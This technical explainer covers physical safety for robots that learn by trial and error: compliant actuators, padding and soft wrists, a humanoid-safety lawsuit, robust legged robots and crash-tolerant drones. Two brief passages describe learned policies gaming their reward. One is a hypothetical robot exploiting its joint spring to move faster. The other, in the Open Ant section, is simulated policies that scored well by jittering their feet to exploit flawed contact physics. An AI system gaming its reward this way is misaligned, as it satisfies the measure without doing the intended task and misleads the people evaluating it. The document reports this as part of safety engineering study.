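1. **The first 8 milliseconds or so.** The link slows down against the flesh while the rotor keeps turning. The spring bends by less than a centimetre, which adds only about 3 newtons. The forearm is struck by 1 kg instead of 5.
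2. **If the forearm is free,** it recoils, and the contact may end there.
3. **If something traps the forearm,** the rotor goes on winding up the spring. The force builds to about 40 newtons over a sixth of a second if the motor is coasting, or to 97 if it keeps pushing at full torque.

The table below compares the peak forces for three versions of this arm, all able to push steadily with 40 newtons. It uses the collision formula and the forearm values from ISO/TS 15066 and DGUV.

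| Drive | Effective mass in the first impact | Free forearm | Clamped forearm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff, 100:1 gears | 5.0 kg | 239 N | 447 N |
| Backdrivable, 10:1 gears, longer motor | 1.4 kg | 181 N | 237 N |
| Series elastic, 100:1 gears | 1.0 kg | 163 N | 200 N |

All three arms stay within the 320-newton limit for a free forearm. With the forearm clamped, the stiff arm exceeds even the brief peak force that DGUV's more lenient rule allows. The other two meet that rule but would have to slow down to stay below the sustained limit of 160 newtons throughout.

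Once the joint is soft enough to separate the rotor from the link during an impact, making it softer hardly lowers the first peak in impact force, because the link's own mass remains. Haddadin and colleagues found that in hard blows to the head, the gears and torque sensors of DLR's lightweight arm already flexed enough to separate the two without any added spring.

Software can make a stiff arm imitate a spring, as in He and Deng's simulated insertion task, but it acts too late to reduce the first peak in force. Even if the controller of the 5 kg arm detected the contact instantly and reversed the motor at full torque, applying 40 newtons at the tip, the arm would take an eighth of a second to stop. The force on the clamped forearm would peak in less than a fiftieth of a second.

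A mechanical spring makes the arm slower and less precise. A 1 kg object in the gripper pulls the tip down by about 2.5 centimetres unless the motor compensates. The rotor has to make about three extra turns to wind the spring from no force to 40 newtons, which takes around 0.07 seconds at 2,900 revolutions per minute. Springs also make a robot harder to simulate, which matters when a policy trains mostly in simulation. For ANYmal, a four-legged robot with series elastic joints, *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained a separate neural network on measurements from the real joints to predict their torque, and used it inside the simulator. *Learning Coordinated Badminton Skills for Legged Manipulators* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained an ANYmal with an added arm to return shuttlecocks.

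### When the spring lets go

A spring also stores energy. If the series elastic arm pushes a jammed plug with 40 newtons, the joint spring holds 40²/(2 × 400) = 2 joules. If the plug slips free, the spring can throw the 1 kg link forward even if the motor has stopped, and the tip reaches 2 metres per second after 10 centimetres. A blow at that speed to a free forearm would peak at 327 newtons, slightly above the limit for brief impacts.

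This weakens two common protections. A speed limit on the motor no longer limits the speed of the link, and a brake on the motor side leaves the spring wound. In *Kick It with Elasticity* (2009), Haddadin and colleagues studied how a robot with elastic joints could use this effect to kick a football faster than its motors alone would allow. A learning robot might learn to use the spring the same way without anyone intending it, if its reward favours fast motion and winding up the spring increases that reward.

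Designers can add a damper, which turns some of the energy stored in the spring into heat, or mechanical stops, which limit how far the spring bends. But a damper passes on more force in a sudden blow, and a spring that has reached its stop no longer separates the rotor from the link. A speed sensor on the link side of the spring is also useful because it measures the speed of the part that would hit someone.

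### Two motors per joint, or a spring with adjustable stiffness

In *A New Actuation Approach for Human Friendly Robot Design*, Zinn, Khatib, Roth and Salisbury (2004) tried to recover the fast response that a joint loses when its motor works through a spring. They gave each joint a large motor, which sits near the base and drives the joint through a spring, and a small motor connected directly to the joint. The controller splits the required torque between them. The large motor supplies the slowly changing part, such as the torque that holds the arm up against gravity, and the small motor supplies the rapid corrections. In a collision, the spring separates the large rotor from the link, and the small rotor adds little mass.

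The approach works because robots seldom need large torques that change quickly. When a task requires them, the small motor reaches its limit and the arm responds late. An exploring policy can easily command such torques, because its random commands may reverse direction at every step. The design also needs two motors, two amplifiers and a more complicated controller for each joint, and it has been used mostly in research.

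A variable-stiffness joint has springs whose stiffness a second motor can adjust. One way to build it copies the paired muscles of the upper arm, with two springs pulling a pulley in opposite directions. Ordinary springs would not work, because tightening both leaves the joint's stiffness unchanged. The springs must get stiffer as they stretch. Suppose each pulls with a force a·x² when stretched by x, and the designer stretches both by x₀. Turning a pulley of radius r through a small angle θ lengthens one spring by r·θ and shortens the other by the same amount. The restoring torque is

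r·a·[(x₀ + r·θ)² − (x₀ − r·θ)²] = 4·a·r²·x₀·θ

The joint's stiffness is therefore 4·a·r²·x₀, and doubling the initial stretch doubles it.

Bicchi and Tonietti (2004), in *Fast and "Soft-Arm" Tactics*, proposed making the joint soft while the arm moves fast and stiff while it moves slowly. The joint's spring then separates the rotor from the link when a collision would be most dangerous, and the arm becomes precise as it slows for the final approach.

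If a learned policy sets the joint stiffness, it may command a stiff joint and a high speed together. The designer then has to calculate the worst case for the stiffest setting, which loses the safety benefit of the softer ones. A fixed mechanism or a separate safety-rated controller could make stiffness depend on speed instead. Tightening the springs to stiffen a joint also stores energy in them, even when the arm is carrying nothing.

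### Tendons, and 1X's NEO

In a tendon drive, cords run from the motors to the joints. A cord can only pull, so each joint needs two cords or a loop. Tendons let the designer place heavy motors away from the hands and forearms. They also need few or no gears, so the joints can be easy to move by pushing on the arm. A cord also stretches slightly in an impact. A tendon drive can still have a high reflected inertia, because a small drum pulling a cord around a large pulley multiplies the rotor's inertia by the square of the ratio of their diameters, just as gears do.

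The company 1X uses tendon drives in its home humanoid, NEO. According to the product page, *NEO*, the robot is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg, and has "low inertia tendon drives" and a soft polymer lattice around its body. NEO learns chores with an AI model called Redwood, and a 1X employee can supervise it remotely while it learns new ones, so its behaviour will keep changing in people's homes.

1X states a Head Injury Criterion below 250, but gives no test method, impact speed or point of contact. In the two-mass model, the score rises with speed to the power of 2.5, so a blow at 8 metres per second, the speed 1X gives for NEO's hands, scores about 180 times as high as one at 1 metre per second. Without the test speed, readers cannot tell whether the stated score covers the worst blow the robot could deliver, and the page cites no outside test that would settle this.

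By a rough calculation, if a hand has an effective mass of 0.5 kg and no covering, hitting a free forearm at 8 metres per second would produce a peak force of about 1,000 newtons, three times the ISO limit. The robot's covering would have to make the contact about ten times softer to bring the force within the limit. 1X may restrict the hands to a lower speed near people, but if it does so in software, the protection depends on that software working.

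NEO is also strong for its weight. 1X lists a payload of 8 kg per arm, so a hand can push steadily with at least 80 newtons in some directions. ISO/TS 15066 allows twice that sustained force on a forearm, but only 65 newtons on a face. NEO can also lift 70 kg with its whole body, which takes nearly 700 newtons. These forces matter for clamping, which the Head Injury Criterion does not measure. 1X covers the joints so they cannot pinch anyone, but a finger can still get caught between NEO's hand and a cupboard door.

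The whole body also carries more energy than the arms, so light arms do little to soften a collision with the torso or a fall. At NEO's walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, its 30 kg body has about 29 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 16 for the half-kilogram hand at full speed. At its listed running speed of 6.2 metres per second, the body has 577 joules.

The same specification shows some of the usual drawbacks of a compliant body. NEO can reach a chosen point to within 1 millimetre and return to it to within 0.1 millimetres, which is good for a home robot but less precise than some assembly work may require. 1X rates the tendon drive for 2 million load cycles at its nominal load and 100,000 at three times that load, and says it can be replaced in a day. If one cycle means one loaded movement, a joint that moved every two seconds around the clock would reach the limit in about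 46 days at nominal load and in just over two days at triple load, though ordinary household use would take much longer. A policy that keeps commanding full force could wear out a tendon long before the robot's owner expected. If the cords stretch with age, the arm will also respond differently to the commands the policy has learned, though 1X says that its AI continually recalibrates the drive.

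### The Figure AI lawsuit

A dispute over another humanoid concerns the forces measured in impact tests. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

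Gruendel ran impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel alleges the robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force that causes pain. Gruendel estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

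These figures are hard to assess without details of the test setup. Pain thresholds vary several-fold between parts of the body, and neither published account of the complaint specifies which one Gruendel used. The reading also depends on how the sensor was mounted. For an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg, the two-mass model gives a force nearly 50% higher against a fixed target than against an equally stiff 4.4 kg head that can recoil. A hard sensor would raise the reading further. These corrections could change the comparison with skull fracture, but a blow at twenty times the pain threshold would still be far above any limit for shared work.

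The complaint also alleges that Figure weakened or left out safeguards. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post on the complaint, lists the loss of a certification for the emergency stop, a lack of reliable sensing of people nearby, and employees standing close to the robots without the required barriers. Gruendel also says that the chief engineer disliked the look of a physical safety feature and had it removed. If Gruendel is right, manufacturers can be as tempted as users to bypass a safeguard, and a manufacturer's decision affects every robot it builds.

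Figure denies the allegations. Landymore reports that a spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that he had received a raise and a favourable review only weeks before his dismissal on 2 September 2025, and that Figure attributed the dismissal at the time to a "change in business direction".

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that no trial had tested any of the claims by early December 2026. Figure has moved to a newer model, Figure 03, and is testing its software in homes. The article says that, by Figure's own count, the software completed 237 of 420 household trials in 30 homes where it had not trained, and that nobody outside the company has tested its home demonstrations. A policy that fails in nearly half its attempts needs a body that is safe when the policy is wrong,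 even though most of these failures may be harmless, such as a robot stalling in front of a dishwasher.

Repeating Gruendel's measurements on the original model may now be difficult. Figure AI announced in *F.02 Decommission* on 30 September 2026 that it had retired its Figure 02 robots and sent them to a Finnish foundry, where they jumped into molten steel. The company said that maintaining them no longer made sense as its newer fleet grew, and that it wanted to protect its proprietary hardware.

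## Soft wrists, hands and coverings

A soft wrist or covering stretches an impact over a longer distance and time, which lowers the peak force. Unlike a lighter arm, it doesn't reduce the energy the arm brings into the collision. Soft material also moulds to whatever it touches, which spreads the force over more of the person's skin and reduces the pressure. It does this without a sensor or computer, so a plain soft skin protects without any sensing delay, as *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) notes.

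### Stiffness and travel

The collision formula F = v·√(k·μ) also works for a padded robot. The pad and the flesh act as two springs end to end, so their combined stiffness is k·k_p/(k + k_p), where k is the stiffness of the flesh and k_p that of the pad. This combined stiffness is always lower than either k or k_p.

If the 5 kg arm with 100:1 gears from the previous section hits a clamped forearm at 0.4 metres per second without a pad, the force peaks at 179 newtons after 18 milliseconds. A pad with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre lowers the combined stiffness from 40,000 to about 2,800, so the force peaks at 47 newtons after 67 milliseconds.

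At 1 metre per second, the same pad would have to compress by 39 millimetres. If it has only 16 millimetres of travel, it is fully compressed when the force reaches 48 newtons, and it has absorbed less than 0.4 joules of the arm's 2.5. Nearly all the rest goes into the flesh, and the force rises to 411 newtons, only slightly less than the 447 newtons without a pad.

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, propose adding this limit to the ISO formula. They subtract the energy stored in a fully compressed pad of travel d from the energy of the collision, which gives

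F = √(k·(μ·v² − k_p·d²))

This version applies only once the pad has reached the end of its travel. The example uses their stiffness and travel values for a commercial pad. The table compares that pad with a stiffer one of the same thickness.

| Pad, 16 mm of travel | Peak force at 0.4 m/s | Peak force at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 179 N | 447 N |
| Soft, 3,000 N/m | 47 N | 411 N |
| Stiffer, 14,400 N/m | 92 N | 230 N |

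The softer pad is better in slow collisions and much worse in fast ones, so a designer has to choose the stiffness for the fastest collision the robot could cause. For an exploring policy, that means the highest speed the hardware or a separate safety controller allows. A pad that resisted with a constant force as it crushed would do better than either spring-like pad. It could limit the peak force in a collision at 1 metre per second to about 141 newtons, because it would resist with its full force from the first millimetre. Many foams come close to this over part of their compression, and lattices of thin polymer struts can behave similarly. A thin fabric cover compresses too little to cushion much, but it can keep fingers out of gaps.

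### Pads and touch-sensitive skins

Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions to find out how much AIRSKIN, a commercial robot skin, reduces the force of impact. AIRSKIN consists of airtight pads with a soft support and pressure sensors inside. The robot stops when a touch raises the air pressure or a leak lowers it. Two of the seven researchers worked for Blue Danube Robotics, which makes AIRSKIN, but the team published all its data.

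They drove a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa, both arms sold for work alongside people, and a 255 kg industrial robot into a force gauge that imitated the back of a hand. When the gauge could slide away, the pads reduced the peak force by 40 to 46%, depending on the robot. Switching on the touch-triggered stop made no further difference, probably because the force peaked before braking had much effect.

The results were less consistent when the gauge could not move. On the UR10e, the pads alone reduced the peak by 6% on average, and in one position they raised it by 1%. This may be partly because a soft pad delays the arm's own collision detection. With the touch-triggered stop switched on, the peak fell by 10% with the arm's gentler stop and by 56% with its emergency stop. Padding therefore helps most when the hand can recoil, and protecting a trapped hand also requires the robot to stop quickly.

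A full skin costs 9,000 to 16,000 euros, depending on the robot, and adds 1.8 kg to the UR10e, which raises the arm's effective mass by 0.9 kg under ISO's rule of thumb. The pads are harder above their electronics, so a measurement at one spot may not hold a few centimetres away. *Soft is Safe* (2025) reviews other designs, including 3D-printed air-filled modules and a fluid-driven skin with adjustable stiffness.

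Some materials stiffen when compressed quickly, which avoids part of the compromise between soft and stiff pads. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, put pads of this kind on a 42 kg humanoid. To test the material, they dropped a 5 kg mass from one metre onto a force sensor. The peak force was 86.8 kilonewtons without a pad, 25.8 with 6 millimetres of the material and 11.2 with 12 millimetres. Ordinary rubber had to be about twice as thick to do as well.

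The pad's thickness still sets a lower limit on the impact force. The falling mass carries 49 joules, and stopping it within 12 millimetres takes an average force of at least 49/0.012 newtons, or about 4.1 kilonewtons, whatever the pad is made of.

When the humanoid's arm struck a sandbag, the pads reduced the highest pressure by 59%, from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. The lower figure equals 800 newtons per square centimetre, more than twice what ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief impact on the forearm muscle. Comparing a sandbag with a forearm is rough, but a large percentage reduction clearly does not make a blow safe for people. The pads also protected the surroundings. A bare elbow joint visibly damaged a concrete floor after 40 drops, while a padded one left no marks.

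### An airbag around the tool

Air-filled covers can compress much further than a thin pad. Wang and colleagues object that inflatable bodies take up space, restrict movement and trap the motors' heat. An airbag that inflates only when needed avoids some of these problems.

*End-Effector Airbags to Accelerate Human-Robot Collaboration* (Weitschat, Vogel and colleagues, 2017) describes an airbag that surrounds the gripper and whatever it holds while the arm moves fast, then pulls back to let the tool work. According to DLR's page on the device, *EE-Airbag*, it inflates in under 0.5 seconds, deflates in under 0.8 and can cover edges with a radius as small as 0.2 millimetres. In tests with a crash-test dummy, an arm with a standard gripper and the airbag could move at 1 metre per second and stay within the force and pressure limits of ISO/TS 15066. DLR concluded that the motion would not qualify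 for approval without the airbag.

The airbag suits a robot that carries sharp objects between workstations, but it cannot protect a finger caught between plug and socket, because the bag has to be out of the way by then. A learning robot also needs a separate controller that keeps the arm slow until the bag's pressure sensors show that it has inflated. Otherwise, a policy that sends ten commands a second could send five fast ones before the bag is full.

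### From factory assembly to robot learning

Factory engineers began putting soft parts in robot wrists to stop pegs from jamming. If a peg arrives slightly off-centre, it catches one edge of the hole, which pushes the peg's tip sideways. An ordinary gripper flexes under this push, and the peg pivots about a point between the fingers, tilts further and wedges in the hole.

A remote centre compliance, a flexible device mounted between wrist and gripper, moves that turning point down to the tip of the peg, so a sideways push there shifts the peg towards the hole without tilting it. Paul Watson of the Draper Laboratory applied in 1976 for a patent on such a device, *Remote center compliance system*, which the US patent office granted in 1978. In *Rigid Part Mating*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Whitney (2004) explains the approach by arguing that trying to prevent errors in fine motion is not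 worthwhile, so engineers should expect them and make the assembly work anyway.

The same reasoning applies to learning robots, but they make larger errors and so need a wrist with more travel. In 2020, Masashi Hamaya and colleagues published two papers on learning assembly tasks with soft robots, using motion-capture cameras to track the peg. A later study from Hamaya's group, *Symmetry-aware Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Assembly under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024), did not use the cameras. Its policy used only the arm's position and force readings, with a memory of earlier ones. After 100 demonstrations and about three hours of practice on a real arm, the policy learned to insert a peg with 1 millimetre of clearance. It also succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts with 0.05 millimetres of clearance, which it had not trained on.

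A soft wrist makes practice safer for a learning robot because each command changes the contact force only a little. In *Robotic Object Insertion with a Soft Wrist through Sim-to-Real Privileged Training*, Fuchioka, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2024) let their policy move the arm by at most 3 millimetres in each direction every 50 milliseconds. They modelled the wrist's vertical stiffness as 1,000 newtons per metre, so one downward command can add only about 3 newtons. With a rigid wrist, the same stiff arm would need a fast force controller to keep the change in force this small.

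A soft wrist stops protecting once its springs are fully compressed. One from 2020 had 11 millimetres of vertical travel, which four such commands would use up in a fifth of a second. If its springs had the same stiffness, they could store only 0.06 joules, the kinetic energy of a 5 kg arm moving at 0.16 metres per second. Such a wrist therefore limits the force of a slow, misdirected push far better than the force of a fast blow.

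In *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation*, Shirasaka, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that stops moving when the springs in its soft wrist compress beyond a set limit. An AI model that interprets images and text then diagnoses the failure and plans another attempt. In simulation, the system succeeded in 83% of trials despite errors of up to 20 millimetres in the hole's position. The wrist keeps forces low during the retries, but stopping at the limit depends on a force sensor and software.

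### The CLAW wrist

Oh, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *A Soft Wrist with Anisotropic and Selectable Stiffness for Robust Robot Learning*, tried to give a wrist more travel without letting it flop about. Their design, CLAW, has two crossed loops of thin metal tape between the arm and the gripper, curved across their width like the tape in a tape measure. These leaf springs bend and twist easily but resist a force in the plane of the tape. Hinges at the ends of the loops let the gripper move sideways anyway, and a small motor can lock them with pins:

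- **Free:** all four hinges turn, and the gripper gives way in every direction.
- **Half-lock:** two hinges lock, which stiffens the wrist in one sideways direction.
- **Full-lock:** all four lock, which stiffens it in both sideways directions and against twisting. Moving the gripper 15 millimetres to the side takes about twice as much force as in the free mode.

In all three modes, the wrist stays soft in the direction the gripper points. It can move about 40 millimetres sideways and compress by about 20. The designers limit the sideways movement to 38 millimetres, 80% of the calculated maximum, because going further could break the wrist. The wrist, gripper and camera together weigh 330 grams, and the parts cost about $550.

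Oh and colleagues compared CLAW with a rigid gripper and with a Fin Ray gripper, whose flexible plastic fingers curl around an object. For each gripper and each of three peg shapes, they recorded 50 human demonstrations and trained a policy to imitate them, repeating the training three times from different random starting points. They tested each combination of gripper and peg in 120 attempts of up to 60 seconds. CLAW succeeded in 76% of attempts, the Fin Ray gripper in 43% and the rigid gripper in 36%.

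The test measured task success, not injury or damage. The rigid gripper often pushed sideways hard enough to trigger an emergency stop, which suggests that the soft wrist also kept forces lower, but the success rates do not show by how much. They also do not isolate the effect of softness, because many of the Fin Ray gripper's failures came from the peg slipping in its fingers. With all three grippers, software also made the arm yield to contact, so the physical softness added to software compliance rather than replacing it.

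### Hands and fingertips

Fingers can also be made soft. Pan, Junge and colleagues (2024), in *Language Conditioned Multi-Finger Dexterous Manipulation Enabled by Physical Compliance*, better isolated the effect of softness by using soft and rigid versions of the same robotic hand. Springs at the base of the fingers let them yield, and a mechanical block made the hand rigid. As a finger yields, its force levels off and stays nearly constant, much as it does with the ideal pad described above.

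The researchers trained a separate policy for each version to turn a medium-sized knob, then tested both on knobs of different sizes. The sprung hand turned them 58% further on average than the rigid hand. When they added random errors of a few millimetres to the arm's position commands, the sprung hand's performance fell by less than 8% and the rigid hand's by 74%. With a small position error, the rigid hand pressed either too lightly to grip the knob or hard enough to push it out of place. Each condition had only ten trials, but the difference under added errors is large.

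The shape of a fingertip can also make up for errors in control. In *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught a four-fingered hand to roll objects between its fingertips without cameras or touch sensors. They tested four fingertip shapes, all cast from the same silicone. Fingertips curved only in the rolling direction succeeded in 83% of trials, compared with 43 to 53% for flat, spherical and crosswise-curved ones, probably because they roll easily the intended way and resist drifting sideways. The comparison didn't test softness, but the researchers chose a medium silicone because softer ones flatten too much and harder ones grip less well.

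### What softness costs

Soft wrists can sag under the weight of the gripper. In its free mode, the CLAW wrist inserted a peg downwards in 90% of attempts. For horizontal insertion, the researchers had to lock the wrist fully to hold the gripper up, and success fell to 45%. A soft wrist can also transmit too little force for a task. In the free mode, CLAW could not turn a sprung door handle, and the arm ended in an emergency stop. With the hinges locked for the turn and released afterwards, it opened the door in all 20 attempts.

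A soft wrist reduces precision because the arm's joint sensors no longer show exactly where the gripper is. Fuchioka and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a peg's position and tilt from the last second of force and arm-position readings. Their best policy inserted a round peg in all 20 attempts on the real robot when the peg was held straight. When the peg was tilted by five degrees, the policy succeeded in 19 or 16 attempts, depending on the direction of the tilt. It inserted a square peg, which it had never trained on, in only 14 of 20 attempts, even when the peg was held straight.

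Soft parts are also hard to simulate. Fuchioka and colleagues adjusted the spring values in their simulator by eye until the simulated wrist moved like the real one. The policy still worked, but matching by eye is too loose for predicting contact forces. Chen and colleagues found no clear differences between the four fingertip shapes in simulation but large ones on the real hand, so a designer who tested only in simulation could have picked the wrong shape.

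A policy can depend on the stiffness it trained with. Suppose it has learned to push a plug into its socket by commanding the gripper to a position 10 millimetres past the point of contact. With a wrist stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the gripper pushes with 10 newtons. If a technician replaces the wrist with one ten times as stiff, the same command produces 100 newtons. CLAW's policy can also choose the wrist's stiffness mode, so the worst case is a fully locked wrist, just as the worst case for a variable-stiffness joint is its stiffest setting.

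Soft parts could change stiffness as they age without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues have not yet studied how their pads age, but they warn that temperature, humidity and repeated loading may alter them. They trained their humanoid to fall onto its padded parts, including knee-first onto extra-thick pads, so if a pad wore out, the robot would land on a part with less protection than it had during training. A simple check for a wrist is to press it a known distance against a fixed block before each session and compare the force with the reading taken when training began.

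## Robots that survive their own trial and error

Learning by trial and error can damage a robot. A factory arm repeats motions that engineers have already checked, while an exploring robot falls over, runs into things and may drive one limb into another. Random commands also make it jerk, and each sudden reversal shifts the load from one side of a joint's gear teeth to the other. Motors that push against something immovable overheat. Parts that withstand each of these loads can still fail from fatigue, as small cracks grow with every repetition.

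Damage also disrupts learning, because the policy has adapted to a body that no longer responds the same way. Designers therefore try to make learning robots tough, quick to repair, or both.

### The Open Ant

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot designed to withstand learning by trial and error. It weighs 1.2 kg and has a round body 15 cm across, with a motor at each hip and knee. It is a one-third-size copy of a simulated robot that researchers often use to test learning algorithms.

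Small robots survive falls more easily than large ones. If a designer doubles every dimension of a robot and keeps the same materials, it weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy. The surfaces that take the blow are only four times as large.

The robot learned to walk from its own experience under two very different algorithms. SARSA(λ), a simple method without a neural network, chose one of eight ready-made leg movements every half second, picking at random about a quarter of the time. Soft Actor-Critic, which trains neural networks, set target angles for all eight joints about eight times a second. Each algorithm had five 80-minute trials. The robot learned to walk in all ten, typically within about an hour, but it walked slowly, reaching 2 to 4 centimetres per second with SARSA(λ).

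The researchers cut Soft Actor-Critic's opening phase of random commands from 5,000 steps to 2,000, partly to protect the robot. The motors still received 16,000 random target angles in the first four minutes.

The geometry and joint limits of the robot's legs prevent the legs from hitting each other or the body, whatever the policy commands. If the robot rolls onto its back, it can bend its knees the other way and keep walking, as long as the policy can use the full 70 degrees of motion in each direction. The Soft Actor-Critic trials limited each knee to a 20-degree range, which probably prevented the robot from recovering this way.

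Most structural parts are 3D-printed, so a researcher can print a stronger version of whatever breaks. The table lists the main failures during development and testing.

| What failed | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tips of the feet wore into holes | Repeated impacts | Printed "socks" of a rubbery plastic |
| Hip cover broke | Stress from walking | A stronger connection |
| Leg shell broke | Someone overloaded it by hand | Internal ribs |
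| Leg housing cracked | Accumulated stress | A stronger connection |
| Body shell cracked | Loose screws | Tightening them |
| Power plug lost contact | Vibration | Wires screwed directly to the circuit board |

During one trial a leg broke off, and the team repaired it within ten minutes. A screw was missing, which may have put too much load on the rest of the leg. A faulty plug was harder to find. The robot kept losing contact with its computer for a moment, and the team found the cause only after an oscilloscope showed that the supply voltage dropped briefly each time.

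Training in simulation would avoid this wear, but good performance there does not always carry over to the real robot. Some early policies scored well by jittering the feet rapidly, which exploited errors in the simulated contact with the floor and did not work on the real robot. Even after the team corrected the simulator, the policy that walked fastest in simulation ranked only sixth among those they tried on the real robot.

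### An arena that turns the robot around

A robot that learns to walk forwards soon reaches the edge of its test area, and somebody has to carry it back. Lupu and colleagues avoided this with a change to the reward. An overhead camera tracks the robot's position p, and each step earns

r = (p_new − p_old)·u

where u is an arrow one unit long that points in the direction the robot should go. A step of one centimetre along the arrow earns 0.01, a step sideways earns nothing, and a step backwards loses reward. When the robot leaves a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres, the arrow turns to point at the centre. It then stays fixed until the robot has crossed the circle and left it on the other side, so the robot walks back and forth for as long as the trial lasts.

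The circle exists only in the reward, so it discourages the robot from leaving but does not physically stop it. A robot that has not yet learned to follow the arrow can still wander off. This matters little for a 1.2 kg robot that moves a few centimetres per second, but a larger one would also need a wall.

The robot's cables were the main reason people still had to step in. It draws power from a wall socket and sends data over a cable, so there are no batteries to charge, but its legs can catch on the cables. When that happened, a researcher paused the trial, untangled the robot and put it back in the circle. This happened more often with Soft Actor-Critic than with SARSA(λ), though the robot also moved more with Soft Actor-Critic. The researchers have not solved the problem, but they suggest retractable cables, pulleys or slip rings, rotating electrical connections that let a cable turn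 without twisting.

### Overheating

To choose the Open Ant's motors, Lupu and colleagues calculated the torque a knee needs to hold the robot up. If n legs share the robot's weight m·g, and a lower leg of length L leans at an angle θ from the vertical, the knee needs a torque of

τ = (m·g/n)·L·sin θ

The researchers assumed two legs on the ground and an angle of 45 degrees. The lower leg is 16 centimetres long. The table compares the results for the standard robot and a cheaper version with plastic gears.

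| | Standard version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of components | About $2,200 | About $500 |
| Mass | 1.2 kg | 0.98 kg |
| Torque needed at the knee | 0.66 N·m | 0.54 N·m |
| Rated torque of the motor | 0.82 N·m | 0.28 N·m |
| Temperature at which the motor cuts out | 80°C | 72°C |

The standard motor provides about a quarter more torque than the calculated requirement. This margin has to cover everything the formula leaves out, such as landings and sudden reversals. The margin may be different on the finished robot, because the knee motor in the parts list is a different variant from the one used in the calculation.

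The cheaper motor has to hold nearly twice its rated torque. Heat grows roughly with the square of the torque, so a leg bearing this load produces almost four times as much heat as at the rated torque. In a stress test, the researchers weighed the robot down until its joints could not move and commanded them to keep pushing. A knee motor of the cheaper version reached its cut-out temperature after about 30 minutes. The standard motors also ran hot, but with heat sinks they stayed below their limit for the full hour. Heat sinks hardly helped the cheaper version, probably because of its plastic housing. It still completed five 80-minute trials, perhaps because a walking leg rests between steps.

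Larger legged robots also overheat. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) loaded a four-legged Unitree A1 with 3 kg. Under an ordinary walking policy, the robot overheated and stopped after about 7 minutes. They then trained a policy that took motor temperatures as input and lost reward when those temperatures exceeded a limit. With this policy, the robot walked for more than 27 minutes and followed speed commands about as well as before.

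Policies have difficulty learning to keep motors cool because a motor can take minutes to overheat, and reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards. With a typical discount of 1% per step and 50 steps a second, a penalty that arrives ten seconds after an action counts for less than a hundredth of its value. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) avoided this delay on a Unitree Go2 by fitting a thermal model to two runs of the robot. They used the model to predict the temperature at which each motor would settle if the robot kept walking in the same way. The prediction changes within a single stride, so training can immediately penalise a gait that would heat the motors too much, and the finished policy needs no temperature readings.

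Their policy also spreads the heat between joints. If two identical motors share a load equally, each produces a quarter of the heat that one motor would produce alone, so the total falls by half. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) instead uses a second policy to adjust the commands of the first as the motors warm up, so the robot sacrifices performance only when it is hot.

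These methods make overheating less likely, but a robot wedged under a table can still overheat, no matter what gait it has learned. It therefore needs a thermal cut-out, even though cutting power to a motor may make a legged robot fall.

### Drones that learn from crashes

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, used collisions as training data when most researchers avoided real flights for fear of crashing. They flew a hobby drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, in a protective hull that kept objects away from the rotors. The drone flew straight in a random direction until its accelerometer registered a collision, then returned to its starting point and set off in another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 40 hours of flying across 20 indoor locations. Even after a bad crash, the hull was cheap and easy to replace.

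The crashes also meant that people did not have to label the images. Those from early in a flight showed a clear path, and those from just before the collision showed an obstacle. A neural network learned to tell them apart. It assessed the left, middle and right of the camera image, and the drone turned towards the side that looked clearer. The researchers tested the drone in six places, two of which had appeared in the training data. On average it flew 22 to 115 metres before a collision, depending on the place, compared with 3 to 26 metres for a system that steered by estimated depth. People steering by the camera image alone flew 69 to 120 metres, though the drone flew farther than they did in a hallway, with and without chairs.

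More recent work tries to keep the drone flying after a crash. The drone in *REFLEX* (Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) weighs 371 grams and has a ring-shaped frame about a thousand times more compliant than a rigid one. The frame could already survive a head-on collision with a wall, but a standard autopilot usually lost control afterwards. The autopilot discards velocity measurements that differ too much from its current estimate. When the drone bounces off a wall, its velocity reverses within hundredths of a second, so the autopilot discards correct measurements and steers by a wrong estimate.

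Hermeler and colleagues added a learned policy that takes over after a collision. It steadies the drone using only its accelerometer, gyroscopes and an estimate of which way is down, while other software restarts the estimates of position and velocity. They trained the policy in simulation, mostly from starting states recorded just after 47 real collisions. The drone recovered from 19 of 22 wall impacts at 5 metres per second, including 15 in a row in one flight. With the standard autopilot, it recovered from 1 of 14. Motion-capture cameras in the room triggered the recovery and supplied the new position, so the drone would need a substitute for them elsewhere.

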